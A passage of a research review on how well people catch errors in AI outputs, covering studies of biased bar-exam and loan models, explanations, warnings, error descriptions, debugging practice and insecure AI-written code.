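Chen and Sundar (2023) collected trust ratings and Anik and Bunt (2021) interviewed participants, but neither study asked people to accept or reject a classification, so neither measured how many errors they caught. The participants' answers may reflect a reviewer's threshold, but they don't measure d′.

An invented case shows how extra trust could let more errors through. In the earlier signal-detection example, the reviewer without a briefing rejects 24 of 40 wrong outputs and 16 of 160 correct ones. If seeing accurate training labels made this reviewer more willing to accept outputs, raising the threshold c from 0.51 to 0.91 while d′ stayed at 1.54, the reviewer would reject about 18 wrong outputs and 7 correct ones. About six more errors would get through, but an employer who looked only at overall accuracy would think the labels had helped,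 because the share of correct decisions would rise slightly, from 84% to about 85%.

Of these studies, only the Karlsruhe study reports what people did when a system was wrong. Kluy and colleagues found that 90% of participants overruled the AI on at least one of its errors. 78.7% overruled it when it missed an odd image, and 70.5% when it reported one that wasn't there. Participants and the AI together gave the right answer 88.55% of the time. Some people checked the images carefully, while others simply followed the AI.

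These figures combine all participants, regardless of what they had heard about the system's training. Participants who heard that humans were heavily involved relied on the AI more, so they may have accepted more of its errors. But they may have relied on it more only in the rounds where it was right, and the combined figures don't show which happened.

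## Two biased predictors: general facts about training versus the specific bias

In two other experiments, participants decided individual cases while seeing a biased model's prediction, which users of the emotion classifier did not do. In one experiment, participants were given true but general facts about the model and its training data. In the other, they were told that the model was biased, and some were also told how its training data made this bias hard to see.

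### A bar-exam predictor that failed every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model to predict who will pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. On the records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, this rule is right 93.7% of the time.

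That is less accurate than predicting that everyone passes. Since 94.8% of the candidates passed, a model that did so would make about 1,040 errors on 20,000 candidates, while the biased model makes about 1,260. The two models differ only in that the biased one predicts every Black man will fail. This avoids an error for each Black man who failed and adds one for each who passed, so the 220 extra errors mean that about 220 more Black men passed than failed. A reviewer who knew nothing about law could therefore have improved on the biased model by overturning all its "fail" predictions.

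Correll and colleagues asked 83 people online to judge whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and some background on the model, including the prestigious university where computer scientists had supposedly developed it. Of the 83, 28 saw nothing else, and 27 also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw those statistics as well as charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of the three most similar candidates in the training data. These profiles gave the candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions. This helped to hide the rule, because the model would have failed Black men who in fact passed.

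The paper calls such material "trust junk". All of it was accurate, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair or when it would be wrong. It also displayed every feature in the training data, which implied that the model used them all, although the model used only race and gender.

People with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their average trust rating was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for people with the barest display. The accuracy statistics alone seem to have had little effect on agreement, which rose when people also saw the material from the training data.

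Over-reliance also rose. Correll and colleagues report that people with the fullest display wrongly followed the model in 89.3% of errors, compared with 75.3% for the others. The wording could refer to the model's errors or the participants' own. If it refers to the model's, the hit rate (the share of the model's errors that participants caught) fell from about 25% to about 11%. Acceptance would then have risen by 14 points for wrong predictions and 13 points for all predictions, so it must have risen by nearly as much for correct ones, which looks like a change in the threshold for accepting any prediction.

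Fewer people noticed the bias when they had more to read. In written answers, 12 of the 28 people given the display that showed the least mentioned a problem with race or gender, and the proportion was lower in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the rule, although three people were partly right. As with the emotion classifier's training images, people can see the pattern only by comparing several cases.

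The groups were small. Participants who saw the barest display rated the model's fairness towards different races lower (3.9 out of 7, against 4.8 in each of the other groups), but ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly. The extra agreement with the model may not all reflect trust. Nearly everybody in the records passed, so the real results of similar candidates would usually have been passes, and a participant might have predicted a pass for that reason and agreed with the model by coincidence. The experiment also had no group that learned the model's actual rule, so it can't show whether more specific information would have helped.

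### A loan model with a visible or a hidden bias

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) gave people specific information in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 350 participants judged whether applicants for small online loans would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women.

The loans came from the lending site Prosper. Its records do not include gender, so Goyal and colleagues assigned each borrower a gender such that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. A model trained on these records learned to count being a woman against an applicant. This is direct bias, because the model uses the protected characteristic itself.

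Models more often discriminate through proxy features, which correlate with a protected characteristic closely enough to stand in for it, as a zip code can for race. American lenders may not consider gender in loan decisions, but removing it from the data doesn't remove its proxies. To create a proxy for gender, the researchers replaced each borrower's gender with a university and assigned many of the women to women's colleges. A model trained on this data marked down applicants from women's colleges without receiving anyone's gender.

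Participants judged ten applicants, answered questions about the model, read a disclosure, and then judged ten more. They were in six groups of 45 to 69 people:

- Two groups saw each applicant's gender. One of them also saw an explanation of every prediction, in the form of a bar chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.
- Four groups saw the applicant's university instead of gender, two with explanations and two without. In each pair, one group later learned how the universities correlated with gender and the other did not.

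All six groups learned from the bias disclosure that, among the first ten applicants, the model had predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. They also learned that this broke the "80% rule", an American guideline that the acceptance rate for a disadvantaged group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the advantaged one. In this report's terms, the bias disclosure is performance information, and close to a description of a failure. The correlation disclosure, a chart of how strongly each college was associated with women or men in the model's training data, is training information. The university groups that did not get this chart learned only that models can discriminate through proxies, such as zip codes for race.

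Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by parity, the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men. A parity of 1 means equal rates. The model's own parity was 0.67, because it accepted two of every five women and three of every five men. The table shows how much each kind of information changed the results. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

| What people received | Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Share citing unfairness as a reason to disagree | Parity of decisions | Accuracy of decisions |
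|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gender shown** | | | | |
| Explanations | −0.89* | +33 points* | −0.13* | +4 points* |
| Bias disclosure, for people with explanations | −0.01 | +7 points | +0.09 | −1 point |
| **University shown** | | | | |
| Explanations | +0.11 | −3 points | −0.10* | +2 points* |
| Both disclosures, for people without explanations | −0.42* | +16 points* | +0.06 | −2 points* |
| Bias disclosure only, for people with explanations | −0.43* | +3 points | +0.10* | −2 points* |
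| Both disclosures, for people with explanations | −0.66* | +22 points* | +0.16* | −2 points* |

### Why people saw the bias and followed it anyway

Explanations exposed the direct bias because the bar chart had a bar labelled "gender", which pointed towards late repayment for women. The university chart had a similar bar for a women's college, but participants had to know that it was a women's college and connect that to gender. One participant, who had been told that the model was biased but had not seen the correlations, thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college but was not sure, and did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

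It is harder to explain why people who noticed the direct bias still accepted fewer women. With explanations, acceptance of women fell by 13 points when gender was visible and by 7 points when only the university was. Acceptance of men did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations help people to rationalise a prediction instead of challenging it, and some participants' written reasons fit this. Several set gender aside and then agreed with the model because the other bars also pointed towards late repayment. People who saw explanations described women's colleges as poor and co-educational colleges as good, in line with the model's weights, so some had apparently accepted the model's bias as a fact about the colleges. People who saw no explanations relied on their own impressions of the colleges.

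The order of events may also have contributed. Participants first heard about fairness in the questions that followed the tenth applicant. Some may have recognised the bias only when a question prompted them, after they had made their decisions.

Explanations also made decisions more accurate, which seems odd if they led people to follow a biased model. The reason lies in how the researchers scored accuracy. They had invented the applicants' genders and universities, so they could not simply look up whether such a person had repaid. They estimated the chance instead:

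P(repays, given finances and gender) ∝ P(repays, given gender) × P(repays, given finances) ÷ P(repays)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The same calculation gives a figure for late repayment, and the two figures are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose half of all borrowers repay on time and an applicant's finances suggest an even chance of doing so. The estimated chance of on-time repayment is then 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5, or 40%, for a woman and 60% for a man. "Late" therefore counts as the better answer for her and "on time" for him, although their finances are identical.

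In the loan data, a participant who refused to hold gender against an applicant would lose accuracy, so the model's bias was not simply a source of errors. By contrast, overturning the bar-exam model's discriminatory predictions would have made decisions both fairer and more accurate. Langer and colleagues point out that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can count unfair outputs. That choice matters here because explanations made loan decisions more accurate but reduced parity.

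### What the disclosures added

The bias disclosure changed little for people who could see gender. Those with explanations had mostly recognised the bias already. They accepted 8 points more women after the disclosure, but the gain in parity was not statistically significant.

When the bias was hidden, telling participants how universities correlated with gender clearly helped them see where the unfairness came from. Among participants with explanations, the share who cited unfairness as a reason for disagreeing rose by 22 points when they learned of both the bias and the correlations, but by only 3 points when they learned of the bias alone. Parity rose by 0.16 with both disclosures and by 0.10 with the bias disclosure alone. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.035, so disclosing the correlations may not have made decisions much fairer.

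Participants without explanations also noticed the hidden bias more after both disclosures, but their decisions did not become significantly fairer. Goyal and colleagues think these participants could not overturn individual predictions because they did not know enough about how the model used the universities. Some participants also had trouble recalling which colleges were for women, which was another obstacle.

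Among people with explanations, the disclosures raised parity by 0.16, but part of that gain made up for the 0.10 drop the explanations had caused. Goyal and colleagues found that parity was only 0.03 higher among people who received explanations and both disclosures than among people who received none of these, a difference that could easily be chance. The share citing unfairness was still 15 points higher, so explanations and disclosures together helped people recognise the bias but did not reliably help them correct it.

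Some of the recovery may also be compliance with the disclosure, which said that decision makers should follow the 80% rule. Participants could satisfy the rule by accepting a few more women, without working out which predictions the bias had affected. No group judged the second set of applicants without a disclosure, so practice might account for some of the change too.

Together with the bar-exam experiment, these results suggest that training information helps when it identifies which outputs to doubt. In the bar-exam experiment, agreement with the model rose when participants were given the size of the dataset and the profiles of similar candidates, neither of which identified such outputs. In the loan experiment, disclosing the correlations between colleges and gender showed participants which outputs to doubt, and their recognition of the bias rose. But the bar-exam information also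 made the model look good, while the loan disclosures made it look bad, so the experiments differ in more than how specific their information was. The closest case to general unfavorable information is the bias disclosure given to participants who saw no explanations. It had no significant effect on how fair they thought the model was, on parity or on accuracy, whether they saw gender or university.

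### Explanations and trust calibration

Developers often offer explanations to improve trust calibration, on the theory that people who see a model's reasons will accept its good predictions and reject its bad ones. If that were generally true, explanations should improve the decisions people make with AI.

In experiments published up to mid-2023, they did not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores among participants. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison:

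| | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations (142 results) | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations (228 results) | 0.65 | −0.21 |

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust their own opinion or the AI's. If so, an explanation cannot fully make up for a reviewer's lack of skill. Neither the loan study nor the bar-exam study required any expertise.

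Explanations can affect people's decisions even when their average effect on performance is near zero. If they make people more willing to accept any prediction, performance will improve where the AI is usually right and worsen where it is often wrong. Across many experiments, these gains and losses could cancel out.

Explanations may also need feedback to be useful. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same experiments, recording whether participants learned the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although that estimate rests on only 24 results and its uncertainty range includes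 zero. This fits the experiments on camouflage and life support, in which feedback and direct experience of failures changed how people used an aid. But none of the reanalysed experiments varied feedback itself, so something else about the studies that provided it could explain the difference.

Results may differ for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. In these papers, people's scores improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways and the analysis didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The larger gain also doesn't show that people caught more errors, since accepting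 more of a very accurate model's output raises scores too.

### Generated explanations and retrieved passages

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, counted missed errors directly. They asked 162 people to check answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that a language model had extracted from three news articles about conserving threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were planted errors. One group could consult the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer, without the article.

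People took 25 seconds per answer with the explanations, 33 with the retrieved passages and 46 with the full article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only about 70% were correct, and they were significantly worse than the other two groups at recognising wrong answers.

The published averages are enough to estimate how much worse. Accuracy counts correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while the acceptance rate counts correct answers accepted and wrong answers accepted. Subtracting one from the other removes the correct answers, and with 30% of answers wrong this leaves

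accuracy − acceptance rate = 0.3 × (2H − 1)

where H is the hit rate. For the group with explanations, 0.808 − 0.865 gives a hit rate of about 0.41. The false-alarm rate, d′ and the threshold c then follow from the same figures.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Retrieved passages | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.07 |
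| Generated explanation | 80.8% | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.15 |

The three groups had a similar d′ and differed mainly in their threshold for rejecting an answer, which was far higher for people with explanations. If 30 of every 100 answers were wrong, people with explanations would miss about 18 errors, compared with 8 for people with the full article and 6 for people with passages. But they would reject only 1 correct answer, compared with 6 for people with the full article and 11 for people with passages. The small differences in d′ mean little, because these estimates come from group averages and d′ is unstable when the false-alarm rate is as low as 2%.

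The harm was concentrated in answers that were lists or summaries. For simple facts, such as a study's location, the groups were about equally accurate. Irons and colleagues attribute the difference between explanations and retrieved passages to the fact that an explanation usually comes with a decision already made, while a reviewer given passages must still decide based on the evidence in them.

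*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of advice. It found that explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning that people accepted correct advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

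In these experiments, the loan model's explanations came straight from its weights and accurately described how it worked. The material about the bar-exam model was accurate but irrelevant. The language model's explanations often supported false answers. People accepted more of the output in all three cases, so their readiness to accept it evidently did not depend on how good the explanation was.

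Participants' beliefs about the source of the explanations may have affected how many errors they missed in the Australian experiment. The instructions said that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so participants had reason to treat a defence of the answer as an independent check. In fact, the same language model had produced both the answers and the explanations. It was instructed to justify each answer, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one instead. Irons and colleagues did not vary the description of the explanations' source, so their results don't show how many of the missed errors it accounts for.

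## Warnings about error rates and descriptions of where a model fails

Reviewers might not need to know about a model's training if they know how often it is wrong, or on which cases. This performance information is the main alternative to training information, and it is often easier to get because testers can measure a model's errors without knowing what caused them. Several experiments have varied the performance information people received and then counted how often they followed wrong advice.

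### An AI that was always wrong about one type of sample

Vicente and Matute asked people to act as clinicians and diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the sample was positive or negative. A supposed AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about ten, all of which had 40% dark and 60% light cells. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

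The first experiment had 175 students. Some read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read neither. The true figures were 16.7% and 83.3%. The second experiment, with 198 people online, used a general warning that AI systems are not infallible, can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but received no recommendations. In the second and third experiments, the AI was always wrong about samples with 60% dark and 40% light cells.

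The table shows how often people misclassified the AI's weak type, the mixture it always got wrong. It also shows how often they misclassified the mirror-image type, a mixture with the proportions reversed, which the AI always got right.

| What people read | Weak type, AI on | Mirror-image type, AI on | Weak type afterwards, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
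| "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| General warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| **Third experiment** | | | |
| General warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| General warning, AI never on | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the only significant difference was between students who read "20% wrong" and those who read no figure. This difference appeared only in the second half of the samples with AI advice, by which time the students with no figure had begun to follow the AI more. The two ways of stating the error rate did not produce significantly different results. Vicente and Matute nevertheless recommend emphasising errors over accuracy. In the earlier research they cite, Lacson and colleagues found that the framing affected how people used an automated aid, but Kim and Song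 found that learning an AI's performance made people accept less of its advice under either framing.

Students who read "20% wrong" rejected 87% of the wrong recommendations, and those who read no figure rejected 71%. On mirror-image samples, the two groups rejected only 7% and 5% of the correct recommendations, respectively. These averages give a d′ of about 2.6 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, with thresholds of 0.17 and 0.55. The estimates are rough because individuals varied widely, but they suggest that the warned students were better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, as well as more willing to reject recommendations in general.

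A warning could have this effect just by making people look properly at the cells, without teaching them anything about the AI. The task was easy enough that people who never had the AI misclassified only 4% of the weak type, so anyone who looked properly would usually see that a recommendation was wrong.

Having an accurate idea of the error rate was not enough to keep students from following wrong advice. At the end of the first experiment, students who had not read a figure for the error rate estimated that 22% of the recommendations were wrong. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true rate, yet they had followed the most wrong advice.

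The general warning was also unreliable. In the second experiment it cut errors on the weak type from 30% to 17%. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people with the AI made about eight times as many of these errors as people without it.

Vicente and Matute see a remaining benefit of the warning after the AI was turned off. People who had used the AI without a warning kept making its mistake significantly more often than people who had never used it, while those who had read the warning did not. But the warned and unwarned groups (15% and 24%) did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this benefit is weak too.

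Warnings can also mislead. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

### Instructions to be sceptical

If people follow wrong advice because they trust it too much, telling them to be sceptical might help. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested this in *Interacting with fallible AI*, with 131 people in four small experiments at Paderborn University. In two experiments, participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had worked out from examples. The other two used pictures of faces and everyday objects, either photographs or AI-generated fakes. Each task had a laboratory and an online version.

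Participants first classified 216 items alone. In a second session, they classified items with advice from a supposed AI. The advice had a 90% chance of being right for the first 72 items, which then dropped in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% and returned to 90% for the last 72 items.

All participants heard that the AI was very good but might make some errors. One group also heard that some errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to other errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The experiment therefore compares a mild warning with a stronger one, and it had no group without a warning.

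Peters and Scharlau calculated d′ for the classification task, so it measures how well people could, for example, tell real images from fakes, not how well they could tell wrong advice from right. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the sceptical group and by 0.89 in the other group. In the abstract, they write that the sceptical instruction worsened performance, but these estimates overlap, and in the discussion they more cautiously report no change with a small tendency to worsen. The instruction seemed to help in only one of the four experiments.

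The drawback is clearer when the results are split by whether the advice was right. Correct advice raised d′ by about 0.13 less in the sceptical group than in the other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that may well be due to chance. Any protection against wrong advice was therefore smaller than the lost benefit from correct advice.

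The paper's counts of accepted advice also show how well people caught the AI's errors:

| Group | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d′ for catching wrong advice | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be sceptical | 55.8% | 14.9% | 1.19 | 0.45 |
| Mild warning only | 54.0% | 14.1% | 1.17 | 0.49 |

The two groups are almost identical on every measure. In Peters and Scharlau's Bayesian analysis, these rejection rates are more than ten times as likely if the instruction had no effect as if it had one. The instruction barely changed even the threshold, which one would expect scepticism to shift.

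These tasks were much harder than counting coloured cells. Working alone, participants had an average d′ of only 0.95, so they often could not have told whether the AI was right even by looking again carefully. The advice to trust intuition may even have hurt, since Peters and Scharlau cite research in which people systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones.

Participants noticed when the AI got worse. Their trust fell and their distrust rose. When the advice improved again, performance recovered, but trust and distrust did not return to their earlier levels. People who reported more distrust lost less from wrong advice but also gained less from correct advice. Differences in people's general readiness to accept advice would produce this pattern.

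One possible weakness is that participants read the instruction only once, before they began. Peters and Scharlau cite a study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen did reduce over-reliance on a language model. They also cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown beforehand did not change users' attitudes to a model's output.

### More checking without better choices

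A warning can make people check more without improving their decisions. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), 93 people, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. They chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated every applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

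One group read only how to use the dashboard. A second group also read that an AI had extracted information from the applications and compared it with the job requirements, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. The second group's text combined a description of how the system works with a warning and an instruction to verify, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A third group instead read about its legal responsibility for the decision. Reading this had no significant effect on checking or choices.

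For the first job, participants who had read about errors opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 for those given basic instructions. For the second, they spent 32 seconds on the transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds for the other group. Several other measures of checking did not differ significantly between the groups.

But their choices were no better. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while people with basic instructions picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. Yet they rated their own decisions at 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for people with basic instructions. A warning that makes people feel more thorough may therefore make them more confident in their decisions without improving them.

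The scores left little room for improvement, and they measured how many suitable applicants participants chose, not how many planted errors they found. Across all participants, those who opened more of the detailed pages also tended to choose better. Kupfer and colleagues take this as a sign that checking helps, but more conscientious or capable participants might both check more and choose better.

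### An adviser with a known success rate

Telling people an AI's accuracy should change little if they already expect it to be about as good as it is. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the effect of disclosing accuracy figures for advisers that ranged from poor to fairly good. Their 545 online participants read transcripts from the 1950s American television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. A random guess is right a third of the time.

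Each participant read five transcripts and picked a contestant in each. They then saw guesses by GPT-4, a language model, for the same transcripts, and could keep their own guess or switch to the AI's. The researchers had selected the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned this score before deciding whether to switch, but not which guesses were right.

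| AI's accuracy | Score disclosed? | Guesses switched to the AI's | Change from people's own accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | −5 points | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | +0.4 points | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | −2 points | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | +2 points | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | about +10 points | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | about +10 points | 46% |

People who did not know the AI's score switched about equally often whether the AI was good or bad. On average, they expected it to be right on about three of the five transcripts. Telling people the score therefore made no difference when the AI was right 60% of the time, and made them switch less often when it was worse than they had assumed. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that people rely on poor advisers because they overestimate the advisers' accuracy.

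Telling people the worst adviser's score prevented the five-point loss in accuracy that its advice otherwise caused. Both groups still finished with about the same accuracy with that adviser, because the people who later learned its score happened to start with worse guesses. Final accuracy differed significantly only with the middle adviser, where people who knew the score did six points better.

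These participants had unusually good information, because the score described the transcripts in front of them, whereas a published accuracy figure comes from test cases that may differ from a reviewer's own. Their options were also limited, because they could only keep their guess or take the AI's. An adviser that is right only 20% of the time on a three-way question does worse than chance, so its choice of a contestant is a reason to pick someone else. Participants could not do that when the AI had made the same guess as they had.

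### Warnings attached to particular cases

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about the particular cases a model gets wrong. Of their 225 online participants, 209 remained after checks on attention and accuracy. The three tasks were telling truthful hotel reviews from fake ones, labelling satellite images, and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, one saw answers from a supposed AI, and one saw the same answers plus descriptions of the AI's weaknesses.

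Each participant labelled 30 items. The AI was right about 19 of 20 ordinary items, but only two of five items of one weak type and one of five of another. Its overall accuracy was 73%, although participants heard that it was 90%. Whenever an item of a weak type came up, the third group saw a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". They did not have to remember the weakness or recognise where it applied, as someone who knows a fact about a model's training usually would.

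In detecting fake reviews, the AI was weak on reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. People given descriptions were about 14 points more accurate overall than people working alone, but not significantly more accurate than people given only the AI's answers. The descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on either type of review where the AI was weak.

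This is surprising, because a review could only be truthful or fake. If a model correctly classifies 20% of the reviews with many exclamation marks, anyone who always chooses the opposite answer will correctly classify 80%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. People working alone were right only 56% of the time on this task, so they could not rely much on their own judgment.

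On satellite images, the AI confused clouds with glaciers and meadows with golf courses. Describing these weaknesses to people made no significant difference to their accuracy, either overall or on the image types where the AI was weak. People were already about 90% accurate without help and could see most of the AI's mistakes themselves.

In the bird task, the AI confused two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. With the woodpeckers, people who saw descriptions of these errors were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers. People working alone also did better than those who saw only the AI's answers, so the descriptions seem to have stopped the AI from misleading people who could already tell the birds apart. The descriptions did not significantly help with the wrens. Overall, people with descriptions were about 8 points more accurate than people working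 alone, and they also did better than the AI by itself.

Descriptions therefore clearly helped people detect failures for only one of the six weak types. Cabrera and colleagues also describe a more consistent benefit, that descriptions led people to rely more on the AI for the ordinary items, where it was nearly always right, but the evidence for this is weaker than their account suggests. In all three tasks, people with the AI's answers did significantly better on ordinary items than people working alone, whether or not they saw descriptions. In the review task, the gain was about 20 points with descriptions and 13 or 14 without, but the difference was not significant. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

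Descriptions also didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it. In the review and bird tasks, people who were given descriptions became more accurate over the 30 items, so some of them may have needed practice to use the information well.

The woodpecker result fits the tissue experiments, in which people could see the AI's mistake if they looked. Information about errors seems most useful to people who can judge the case themselves but would otherwise defer to the AI. However, the studies compared here differ in many ways, and the third tissue experiment shows that a warning can fail even when people are able to see the mistake.

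A description of this kind identifies where a model fails but doesn't explain why. Cabrera and colleagues based their weak types partly on published tests of image classifiers and research on the failures of language models. Facts about training could likewise suggest what to test. Developers who know that their data contained few photographs of wrens have a reason to measure the model's accuracy on wrens, and they can then give reviewers the result without mentioning the data.

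### Errors that the description leaves out

Drawing attention to some errors may make others easier to miss. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that when an AI's common failures belong to well-defined groups, the AI seems more reliable and people rely on it more for everything else. They count this added reliance as a benefit, which it is for most items, but the AI was also wrong about one of the 20 ordinary items, and no description covered that error.

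Cabrera and colleagues' accuracy measure would barely show the harm, since a participant who accepts all 20 answers gets 19 right and still misses the one error. They do not report separately how often participants caught that error. Each group saw only about 25 such errors per task, so even a large change would have been hard to establish. The closest evidence is still the Berlin life-support experiment, in which practice with missed alarms didn't help people catch wrong diagnoses.

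Examples might show people weaknesses that nobody has thought to describe. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), presents a method that looks for regions of similar cases around a model's failures and uses examples from them to teach people when to rely on the model. Cabrera and colleagues discuss this method and think such examples could fill gaps in written descriptions. But the method needs cases where somebody knows that the model failed, so it can't prepare people for a failure that has not yet appeared.

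### Practice at finding the errors

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) also tried to teach with examples, but let people look for the errors themselves. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer, with the words that had most influenced it highlighted in colour. They judged ten reviews before a practice session and ten after it. The AI judged eight reviews in each set correctly.

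In the practice session, 177 of the participants "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. For each review, they decided whether the AI's answer was correct, adjusted highlights that seemed wrong, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback. He and colleagues expected debugging to teach people when to rely on the AI.

| People who debugged the AI | Before | After |
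|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when they had disagreed | 34% | 28% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The fall in accuracy was statistically significant. People took less of the AI's advice after the practice, but they became no better at resisting its errors. They also continued to underestimate the AI, guessing both before and after the practice that it was right about six of ten reviews.

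He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off. The practice may have made this worse, because the AI was wrong about four of the eight practice reviews, compared with two of every ten in the main task. Anyone who took the practice reviews as representative would have concluded that the AI did no better than chance. The decline was somewhat larger among people who saw the AI's wrong answers first, but the difference was not significant.

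These figures compare the same people before and after debugging, so some of the change may be due to fatigue, as sessions lasted 51 minutes on average. Still, there is no sign of the improvement that the Berlin students gained from practice with failures. Those students could open a gauge and see that a diagnosis was wrong, whereas someone reading a hotel review has only the text. Knowing that the AI makes mistakes doesn't make a fake review easier to recognise.

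## Developers reviewing insecure or faulty code from AI tools

A programmer who doubts a piece of code can run it, test it and look up the functions it uses. But many security flaws don't show when a program runs. A database query can return the right records to ordinary users and still let an attacker read the whole database, so a developer who checks only that the code works will accept it.

### Two early experiments

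The first experiments compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours to solve a set of security-related problems. An assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, was available to 33 of them but not to the other 14. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how many wrote a secure solution to each of the five problems the researchers analysed.

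| Problem | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

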